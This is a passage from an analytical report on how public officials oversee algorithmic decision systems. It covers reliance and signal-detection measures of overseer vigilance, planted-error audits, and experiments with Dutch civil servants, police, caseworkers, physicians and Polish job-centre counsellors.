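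Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, even if both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether an AI's advice led someone to abandon the right answer or she would have got it wrong anyway, but it makes no difference to the claimant. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes. The officer makes the same mistake herself in 60 cases. In the other 40 she is right at first, but she switches to the system's answer in ten. Her correct self-reliance is 75 per cent, but 70 of the 100 mistakes go uncorrected.

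Many researchers would call that 70 per cent her "over-reliance". The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance as the number of switches from right to wrong divided by the number of cases of initial disagreement, which would give a much lower figure. Readers therefore cannot compare rates of over-reliance across experiments without checking the denominators.

Separate rates are still better than a combined one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised correct reliance compared with explanations based on the features the AI had used, but lowered correct self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for following good advice and rejecting bad advice by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants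 overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The gain seems to have come from following the AI more often, which does not help an overseer catch its errors.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two rates with final accuracy when there are only two possible answers and the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. With *h* for the person's accuracy alone, *m* for the machine's, *R* for correct reliance and *S* for correct self-reliance, it can be written as:

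accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*S* + (1 − *h*)*mR*

Suppose an officer is right 80 per cent of the time alone and works with a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. If *R* and *S* are both 0.7, she can tell good advice from bad to some extent, and her final accuracy is 92 per cent. If she follows the system every time, *R* is 1, *S* is 0 and her accuracy is 95 per cent. *Beyond AI advice* likewise finds that accepting an AI's advice freely, with little ability to tell when it is wrong, can work better than having a second person settle each disagreement between the first person and the AI.

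Recording a first judgement also changes the behaviour the office wants to measure. Judging first was one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so officers who do it for a study may be more careful than they are on an ordinary day. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by separating the two judgements. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts gave up a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice. However, experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of those reversals might have happened anyway. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

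### Time spent and evidence opened

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests comparing the median time people spend on a review with the time available, which should exceed what a competent reviewer needs. If a file takes two minutes to read and the officer accepts the proposal after six seconds, she has not read it. A long review time is little evidence of careful review, since she may have been on the telephone or, as may have happened in the circuit-board experiment, looking without much thought.

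The share of cases in which an officer opens an independent record, such as the employer's letter, is more closely related to checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the differences between them. They also used its explanations more in their decisions, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. An office should therefore count how often officers open the claimant's records separately from how often they open the system's reasons. It should keep both counts for each kind of case, since a vigilant officer opens more files where errors are more likely.

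Counting an officer's clicks and edits measures how involved the officer is with a system but not how well they check it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with varying control over its plans and actions. Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors, but in some tasks it made the plans worse. It also did not bring people's trust into line with the results, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible.

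### Signal detection

Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily she acts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that it suits human oversight, where the two kinds are wrong and correct outputs.

The theory assumes that the officer forms an impression of how wrong each proposal is. Wrong proposals look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. She overrides a proposal when her impression passes a threshold. Overriding a wrong proposal is a hit, and overriding a correct one is a false alarm.

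Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas, which assume that both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread:

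*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the officer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to override, and a negative *c* means she overrides readily. The meaning of the sign of *c* depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* counts taking good advice as a hit, so a positive *c* in that paper means reluctance to accept advice.

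Someone who accepts nearly everything has a high *c* and someone who rejects nearly everything has a low one, but either may have a *d′* of 0. A single scale from loafing to opposition cannot record both measures. Vigilance needs a good *d′* and a threshold that suits the consequences of each kind of error. A low *d′* may not be the officer's fault, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poorly designed interfaces and too little time to see the information among the reasons overseers miss signs of a problem.

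### Four officers, one system

Suppose four officers each review the same 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. Suppose also that overriding a wrong proposal always produces the right decision, and overriding a correct one always produces a mistake. Officer A accepts everything. Officer B overrides 35 of the wrong proposals and 10 of the correct ones. Officer C overrides 200 proposals at random, and officer D overrides 45 at random.

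| Officer | Wrong proposals overridden (of 50) | Correct proposals overridden (of 950) | Override rate | Final accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 95% | Undefined | Undefined |
| B | 35 | 10 | 4.5% | 97.5% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 10 | 190 | 20% | 77% | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | About 2 | About 43 | 4.5% | 91% | 0 | 1.7 |

For officer B, the hit rate is 35/50, or 0.70, and the false alarm rate is 10/950, or 0.0105. Since *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.0105) is −2.31, *d′* is 2.83 and *c* is 0.89.

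B and D have the same override rate, close to the system's true error rate of 5 per cent, so a manager who saw only that figure would rate both equally well. D catches about two errors and overturns about 43 sound decisions. An override rate alone therefore cannot distinguish vigilance from chance, and this also applies to the rates public agencies publish. Officer C overrides more than four times as often as B and does far more damage. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading the rate together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a review of individual cases.

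Final accuracy is also misleading without a baseline. Officer A's 95 per cent comes entirely from the system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests that let candidates use AI, recommends first asking how well the AI does alone. Compared with the system alone, A adds nothing, B raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, C lowers it by 18 and D lowers it by 4.

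A small audit would separate B from D. If a senior colleague rechecked ten of each officer's overrides, she would expect to find about eight of B's justified and probably one or none of D's. To learn how many errors an officer misses, she would also have to recheck acceptances, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping. Rechecking acceptances takes more work because most are correct, whoever makes them. In 200 acceptances per officer, she would expect to find about three errors for B and ten each for A and D.

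Officer A has no *d′* because *z*(0) is minus infinity. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total. That would give A a hit rate of 0.5/51, a false alarm rate of 0.5/951 and a *d′* of about 0.9, which suggests modest skill even though she has never overridden a proposal. Her *d′* is above zero only because there are far fewer wrong proposals than correct ones. An office would do better to report that she overrode no proposals.

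### Choosing the threshold

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection to find the best threshold, given how common the problem is, how well the person detects it and what each kind of mistake costs. With *e* for the system's error rate, the standard result is:

best *c* = ln[((1 − *e*) ÷ *e*) × (harm of a mistaken override ÷ harm of a missed error)] ÷ *d′*

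If both mistakes are equally harmful, officer B's best *c* is ln(19) ÷ 2.83, or about 1.04, so her actual threshold of 0.89 is nearly ideal. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm, as in the earlier example of wrongly stopped payments, her best *c* is close to 0. At that threshold, with the same sensitivity, she would override about 46 of the 50 wrong proposals and 77 of the correct ones. Her final accuracy would drop to 92 per cent, below that of officer A, who reads nothing. The harm from her decisions would fall from 310 units to roughly 155, compared with 1,000 from A's, so ranking the three results by accuracy would put the least harmful one last.

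The best threshold also depends on what the system has just done. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calculates one threshold for cases that an alarm has flagged and another for the rest, because a real problem is more likely in the flagged cases. A benefits office might similarly want officers to override its system more readily on types of claim that the system has often got wrong.

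### Rare errors and planted ones

Every measure of detection depends on having enough errors. Officer B's hit rate of 70 per cent comes from 50 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent. If the system erred only once in 200 cases, her 1,000 cases would contain about five errors. Catching four of them would give an interval from about 38 to 96 per cent, which fits both a mediocre overseer and an excellent one. At 200 cases a day, she would need ten weeks to meet 50 errors. Finding out whether she catches errors against young men as often as errors against pensioners would take far longer.

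An office can measure vigilance by planting errors in the automated decisions, because it then knows the right answer in those cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many planted errors a reviewer catches over time. The office must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

Even so, the officer's hit rate in a week with many planted errors probably overstates the share of errors she catches in a normal week, because people find targets more easily when targets are common. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A colleague asked to invent 20 mistakes will tend to change dates and sums, whereas the system's mistake in the back-pay case was a plausible reading of a genuine payroll entry. Reusing real errors from successful appeals would help, though it would leave out the kinds of error that nobody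 has noticed yet.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these measures come from experiments that differ from the work of a benefits office. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices at the task or with AI, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Most tasks had two possible answers and a fixed correct one. In 20 studies, participants also had to make a decision before seeing the advice, which few offices require.

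Schemmer and colleagues paid 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a bonus of 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. Otherwise, each participant would have seen only about two AI errors, too few to measure correct self-reliance. But a person who always followed the AI would have scored 50 per cent in the experiment and 86 per cent on a normal run of reviews. The experiment allows a fair comparison between people who saw explanations and people who did not, but its rates are weak evidence of how many errors an officer would catch if one proposal in 20 were wrong and she had 199 other cases that day.

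### Decisions without a known right answer

Calculating a hit rate, a false alarm rate or either of Schemmer's measures requires an independent record of which decisions were right. Researchers can check a judgement about a hotel review against whether the review was fake or genuine, but public offices often have no such record for their decisions.

Appeals are only a partial measure of an officer's vigilance. Claimants may appeal when a payment stops, but nobody appeals when one wrongly continues. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. An officer whose claimants rarely appeal could therefore seem more vigilant than she is.

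The office could instead ask experienced staff to decide a sample of cases again, without seeing the system's proposal or the officer's decision. Even a few mistakes by these reviewers would distort the results, because correct proposals far outnumber wrong ones. If reviewers misclassified 3 per cent of the 1,000 proposals at random, they would label about 77 as wrong, and more than a third of those would be correct. Officer B's measured hit rate would fall from 70 to about 44 per cent and her *d′* from 2.8 to 2.1, although her behaviour had not changed. Having two people classify each case, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce the distortion but cost two or three times as much.

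Some decisions have no single right answer for reviewers to find. Two competent officers may disagree about whether a family's hardship justifies leniency, and the rules may allow either decision. Unfairness raises a similar difficulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that nobody can measure how well overseers detect it without first choosing a standard of fairness, and that the various definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. They compare two ways of checking whether oversight works. A checklist is cheap, but it may record that an officer received training without showing that she can do the job. Testing whether overseers catch bad outputs provides that evidence, but it is expensive and the results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance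 by running tests where a checklist gives no clear result.

Researchers can measure how far a system's output moves decisions even when nobody knows the right answer. They give officials identical files and vary the system's proposal at random. If 70 per cent of officials stop a payment when the system proposes stopping it, and 30 per cent do so when it proposes continuing, the proposal has shifted decisions by 40 percentage points. That figure cannot show whether the officials were wise to follow the system.

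## Experiments on how officials treat algorithmic advice

Few researchers have run experiments on how algorithmic advice affects public officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three Dutch studies, the last with civil servants. They found no automation bias in any of the studies, and they found selective adherence among citizens but not among civil servants. Both findings are less clear than they look. Other experiments, with police officers, recruiters and employment caseworkers, measured different things, so their results are hard to combine.

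### Choosing which teacher to let go

All three studies used the same task. Participants acted as board members of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from human resources and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

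The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8. One had a positive written evaluation, one a mixed one and one a negative one, and the lowest score never went to the teacher with the negative evaluation. The evaluations served as a warning signal, because following the scores meant letting go a teacher whom human resources rated above one of her colleagues. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

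The participants in the first two studies, in February and March 2020, were Dutch citizens, who can sit on school boards as volunteers. Those in the third, in February 2021, were civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 would mean that people followed the algorithm and the human experts equally often.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
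|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

Most people in every group chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens were about as likely to follow an algorithm's score as an expert's, while civil servants followed the algorithm's less often. In the two citizen samples combined, the odds ratio for following the algorithm rather than the expert was 1.07 (interval 0.77 to 1.48). If 10.5 per cent of citizens follow an expert's score, the share who follow an algorithm's could be from about 8 to 15 per cent.

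### Why the comparison with experts is not enough

Earlier experiments on algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice compared advice with no advice, so they could not show whether people would have reacted the same way to a human professional's score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc solved that problem by comparing algorithmic advice with human advice, but this comparison cannot show whether people check the advice they are given. A benefits officer who accepts 98 per cent of proposals unread, whether they come from a computer or a colleague, would show no difference between the two sources (an odds ratio of exactly 1).

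The overall rate at which participants followed the score is more informative. About nine in ten rejected it, which is good evidence against the strong form of automation bias, in which people see contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The studies are much weaker evidence about people who never look for contrary evidence. The written evaluations were in the same table as the scores, so nobody had to search for them. Participants also made only one decision, with no other cases waiting and no earlier experience of the system being right.

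Rejecting the score also took no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Rejecting the score does not amount to vigilance either. Participants had been given a reason to think the score was very accurate, but no information about the accuracy of the written evaluations. Many may have found a description more convincing than a number, and so replaced one unchecked piece of advice with another. The citizens rejected the consultants' scores as often as the algorithm's, so algorithm aversion can't explain their choices.

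### A Moroccan-Dutch surname

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. For the others, she had a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when the teacher was named El Amrani, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch surname.

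The odds ratio was 1.50 (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). The result is significant only on a one-sided test, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc can defend that choice because they had registered the direction of the effect in advance. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 per cent against 7 per cent and was no longer significant.

Nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. They followed it against El Amrani in 12.9 per cent of cases and against the teacher with a Dutch name in 6.2 per cent. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combine the two groups because the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. That is reasonable, but the algorithm group's gap of one percentage point is hardly evidence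 that people follow algorithms selectively.

The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so some participants may have let her go because of her name, regardless of her score. A further group in which she had the highest score would have shown how many participants did this.

Experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review, come closer to isolating it. Laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and followed an algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A general readiness to accept high scores cannot explain why they also followed low scores more for white defendants. A study of court records in Kentucky found that judges overrode low risk scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants, but the scores were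 not randomly assigned.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

The surname had the opposite effect among civil servants, who followed the score in 5.0 per cent of cases when it counted against El Amrani and 8.3 per cent when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.35 to 0.91). The gap was similar whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert.

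Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this, and the civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm, to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk benefit claims, partly based on nationality, and its staff then checked the flagged claims by hand. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and made some repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the third study.

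A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Another 498 said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms. In this group, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the experts, a difference that was not significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this to suggest that the scandal, rather than an inherent distrust of algorithms, caused the overall result.

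That inference is shaky. If the 498 were evenly split between the two kinds of advice, the published figures imply that about 3.6 per cent of the remaining 847 followed the algorithm and 8.5 per cent the experts. Both groups therefore followed the algorithm less often than the experts, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*z* is about 1.4). Those who knew about government algorithms may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their jobs.

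A comparison with the earlier studies supports the authors' case more strongly. Civil servants followed the experts nearly as often as citizens had (8.6 against 10.5 per cent), but followed the algorithm less than half as often (4.8 against 11.1 per cent). Something seems to have put them off algorithms in particular. The scandal is an obvious possible explanation, but the two samples also differed in profession and came from different survey panels. The civil servants were 55 years old on average, and 71 per cent were highly educated.

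Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a panel linked to the government. This would explain the result for El Amrani at least as well as a real change in attitude would. Researchers would have needed to test civil servants before the scandal or citizens after it to distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the study now would at least show whether the pattern has lasted.

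### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with Dutch police officers in May 2021, four months after the government resigned. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

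The team had learned from interviews with officers which place fitted professional judgement. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to head for the highway. The AI recommended the expected place in some cases and the other place in the rest, with or without a short explanation. The final sample had 124 officers, who completed 294 cases.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted their judgement. When it did not, they averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, though explanations made no significant difference overall. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought, rather than blindly trusting AI.

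The first half of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the trust scores, which were above the midpoint of 4 even for advice that contradicted the officers' judgement. These scores are also weak evidence against the idea that the benefits scandal had turned Dutch officials against algorithms in general.

The second half goes beyond the published analysis, which does not report how often officers followed each kind of recommendation. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, with the odds rising by about 28 per cent for each point of trust. Trust in the two kinds of advice differed by 0.38 points, which would raise the odds of following by only about 10 per cent, or the probability by roughly two percentage points. Agreement may also affect choices in ways that don't involve trust. To find out, the team would have needed to compare officers who received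 advice with officers who did not. It did run a group without advice, but left it out of the article because data from that group could not be used to test the registered hypotheses.

Trusting advice more when it matches one's own view is also not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer picks the right place 70 per cent of the time, the AI does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is then right in 90 per cent of the cases where they agree and 63 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so a rational officer would trust it more when it agreed with her. To demonstrate confirmation bias, the team would have had to show that the gap in trust was larger than the officers' own accuracy justified.

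Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar pattern among psychologists, who trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement.

### A biased AI and a fair one

Researchers led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants worked in human resources and banking rather than government, but their task resembles the decisions officials make about applicants.

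The team first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the person they chose did well. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The team told those who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

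The professionals followed both AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

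Yet the generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. A small influence on each decision was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, although an auditor who looked at the low rate of agreement might have concluded that the overseers were limiting the AI's influence.

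The warning about discrimination did not reduce how much people followed the generic AI. That is poor calibration if their job was to prevent discrimination, but the experiment paid them for picking good performers, not for being fair. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

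Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people followed the generic AI more when its grades matched their preferences. This would happen even if everyone gave the AI's grade the same weight and added their own preferences to it. Their analysis supports this simpler explanation, because personal preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The experiment therefore shows that discrimination persisted despite human oversight, but it gives little evidence that selective adherence is a separate process.

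### Trials in working offices

In a survey experiment, nobody's job or benefits depend on the answer. A few researchers have instead introduced algorithms at random into real services.

In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?* (2024), Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a Danish unemployment insurance fund that was introducing a decision-support tool for counselling newly unemployed people. They found no evidence that the tool made staff more cynical about change or more tired of it, though exploratory analyses suggested that the average might hide small effects or differences by length of service. The trial may be relevant to opposition, since cynical staff may be readier to reject a tool. It did not measure whether anyone followed or checked the tool's advice, and an employee can welcome a new system without ever questioning it.

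In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed how caseworkers behaved in an experiment run in 2013 and 2014 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed, and the employment service wanted caseworkers to give early help to those at risk of long unemployment. The 86 caseworkers saw the algorithm's prediction for a random half of 3,183 job seekers, after recording their own.

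The caseworkers adjusted their expectations when they saw the predictions, but did the opposite of what the service wanted by putting more effort into people who were predicted to find work quickly. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting with these job seekers within a month. Those job seekers then left unemployment sooner, with no change in their later wages. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

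Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors monitor results, so a caseworker looks bad if a job seeker stays unemployed after a favourable prediction, but has an excuse if the prediction was unfavourable. The same caseworkers did not favour easy cases when they had no prediction to live up to, which suggests they were not simply avoiding hard work. Arni and Körtner developed their formal model to explain these results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

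The caseworkers took the algorithm seriously and worked harder because of it, but they put the extra effort into protecting themselves from blame rather than helping the people who needed it. A benefits officer whose manager could see the system's confidence in each proposal might similarly check most carefully the cases in which a mistake would be hardest to excuse.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a US trial covering 4,681 cases in which child-protection teams decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would later enter foster care. They did not have to look at the score or follow it. This setup is closer to ordinary office work than a survey that shows everyone the advice, because officials can ignore a voluntary tool by never opening it.

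### Recent experiments and language models

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the general public. The cadets had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. Training may explain these differences, but so may the academy's selection of students. The researchers also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, or the reverse, which is evidence against treating the two as opposite ends of a single scale.

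König and Weißmüller (2025) ran a choice experiment with 300 German civil servants on delegating the counselling of citizens to AI. The civil servants cared most about whether the AI could serve clients well, and less about saving effort. This is mildly reassuring about their motives. However, being willing to delegate a task is different from reviewing the result, and people may not admit in a survey that they want less work.

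No experiment on how officials review a language model's advice appears to have been published, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. On the two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, correct reliance was 64 per cent and correct self-reliance was 65 per cent.

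Physicians adopted the model's correct advice in 77 per cent of cases when a citation supported it and in 34 per cent when none did. They resisted its wrong advice in only 35 per cent of cases with a supporting citation, compared with 92 per cent without one. The researchers sorted answers by whether a citation supported them, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. If the effect carries over to public offices, officers would be much more willing to accept a proposal when the model quotes a regulation next to it, including when the regulation does not apply.

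### Placing the results on the scale

| Participants | What the experiment measured | Closest place on the scale | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizens | Following a score despite a warning signal | None | They rejected experts' scores equally often |
| Dutch civil servants | The same | Mild algorithm aversion | They also rejected most of the experts' scores |
| Dutch police officers | Trust in recommendations | None | Nobody recorded whether they checked anything |
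| Recruiters and bankers | Choices between applicants | Algorithm aversion | The biased AI still changed their choices |
| Danish fund employees | Cynicism and fatigue | None | The trial did not measure reliance |
| Swiss caseworkers | Expectations and effort | None | They believed the predictions but helped the wrong people |
| West Point cadets | Automation bias and aversion | Closer to vigilance than the public | The two errors did not move together |
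| Physicians | Switching to a model's answer | Both sides of the middle | They underused good advice and accepted bad advice |

The scale describes how a person tends to respond, which can only be established by observing many decisions. Participants in the Dutch teacher studies made one decision each, and the police officers made at most three. If 11 per cent of people follow a score once, that does not show whether they would follow every score.

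The type of task matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experiments showing automation bias often used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study left an AI's unfair marks uncorrected, even though they knew the work well. The civil servants in the Dutch studies made a decision about teachers' contracts that most of them would never face at work.

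## How officials oversee algorithms in daily casework

Most officials in those experiments judged a few invented cases, with no clients waiting and no manager reading the log. Officials doing real casework have responded to algorithms in very different ways. Many Polish job centres considered a profiling algorithm useless, yet their staff changed less than 1% of its results. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, call workers often went against scores that a software fault had made too low. The two groups worked under very different conditions, and they may also have differed in character.

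### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to use an algorithm that determined what help each unemployed person could apply for. As *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains, the algorithm's supporters said it would standardise assessments and make spending more efficient. Critics of the old system had accused job centres of creaming, or giving the most skilled people first access to support.

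*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the algorithm used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, such as the person's age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the answers on a fixed list. The ministry told counsellors in its guidance to keep this list hidden from clients. Each answer scored between 0 and 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The software used the scores to calculate the person's distance from the labour market and readiness for work, and then assigned one of three profiles.

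Profile I was for the people rated most employable, and profile II gave access to the widest range of services. People in profile III could get none of the regular services, only special programmes that few job centres ran. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Someone wrongly placed in profile III could therefore lose nearly all help, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found no procedure for appealing against the profile.

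Counsellors could change the profile, but they were expected to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They changed 0.58 per cent of profiles.

That figure does not establish that counsellors approved of the tool or that it was accurate. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool's designers had misconceived its basic variable and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their results. Nobody has published a count of wrong profiles, but a tool built this way seems unlikely to have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

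The official training material also allowed counsellors to change a profile when a client's attitude did not seem to match the client's answers. This is an odd reason to override the algorithm, because it addresses dishonesty by clients rather than mistakes by the algorithm.

### Decisions that the Polish log missed

Counsellors had a lot of influence over the profile before the software calculated it. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to take a job, and the 22 permitted answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Some counsellors ticked the nearest answer for a homeless client, such as "too much competition". Others looked for a second problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Still others made sure that the client ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

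Many answers were also conditional. A client might accept a long commute if the pay was good enough, but the counsellor had to record the client as either willing or unwilling. Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. The log would show all these cases as accepted results unless the counsellor formally changed the profile afterwards.

A later study of the same tool, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff were reluctant to override it even though they were critical of it. The study attributes this partly to counsellors working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Such workarounds are not passive acceptance, but they are not necessarily active vigilance. A counsellor who picks an answer to get a homeless man the right help has used her judgement well, but one who picks one because she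 assumes he does not want to work may have introduced an error.

Staff also made choices after the software had assigned a profile. A legal exception let them offer profile II services to people in profile I, and one manager described using it to pick the clients most likely to find work, which he called "picking raisins". Staff had an incentive to do this because job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses.

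### Four groups of factors

*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study using qualitative and quantitative methods, sorts the influences on oversight of the Polish tool into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska includes examples of each.

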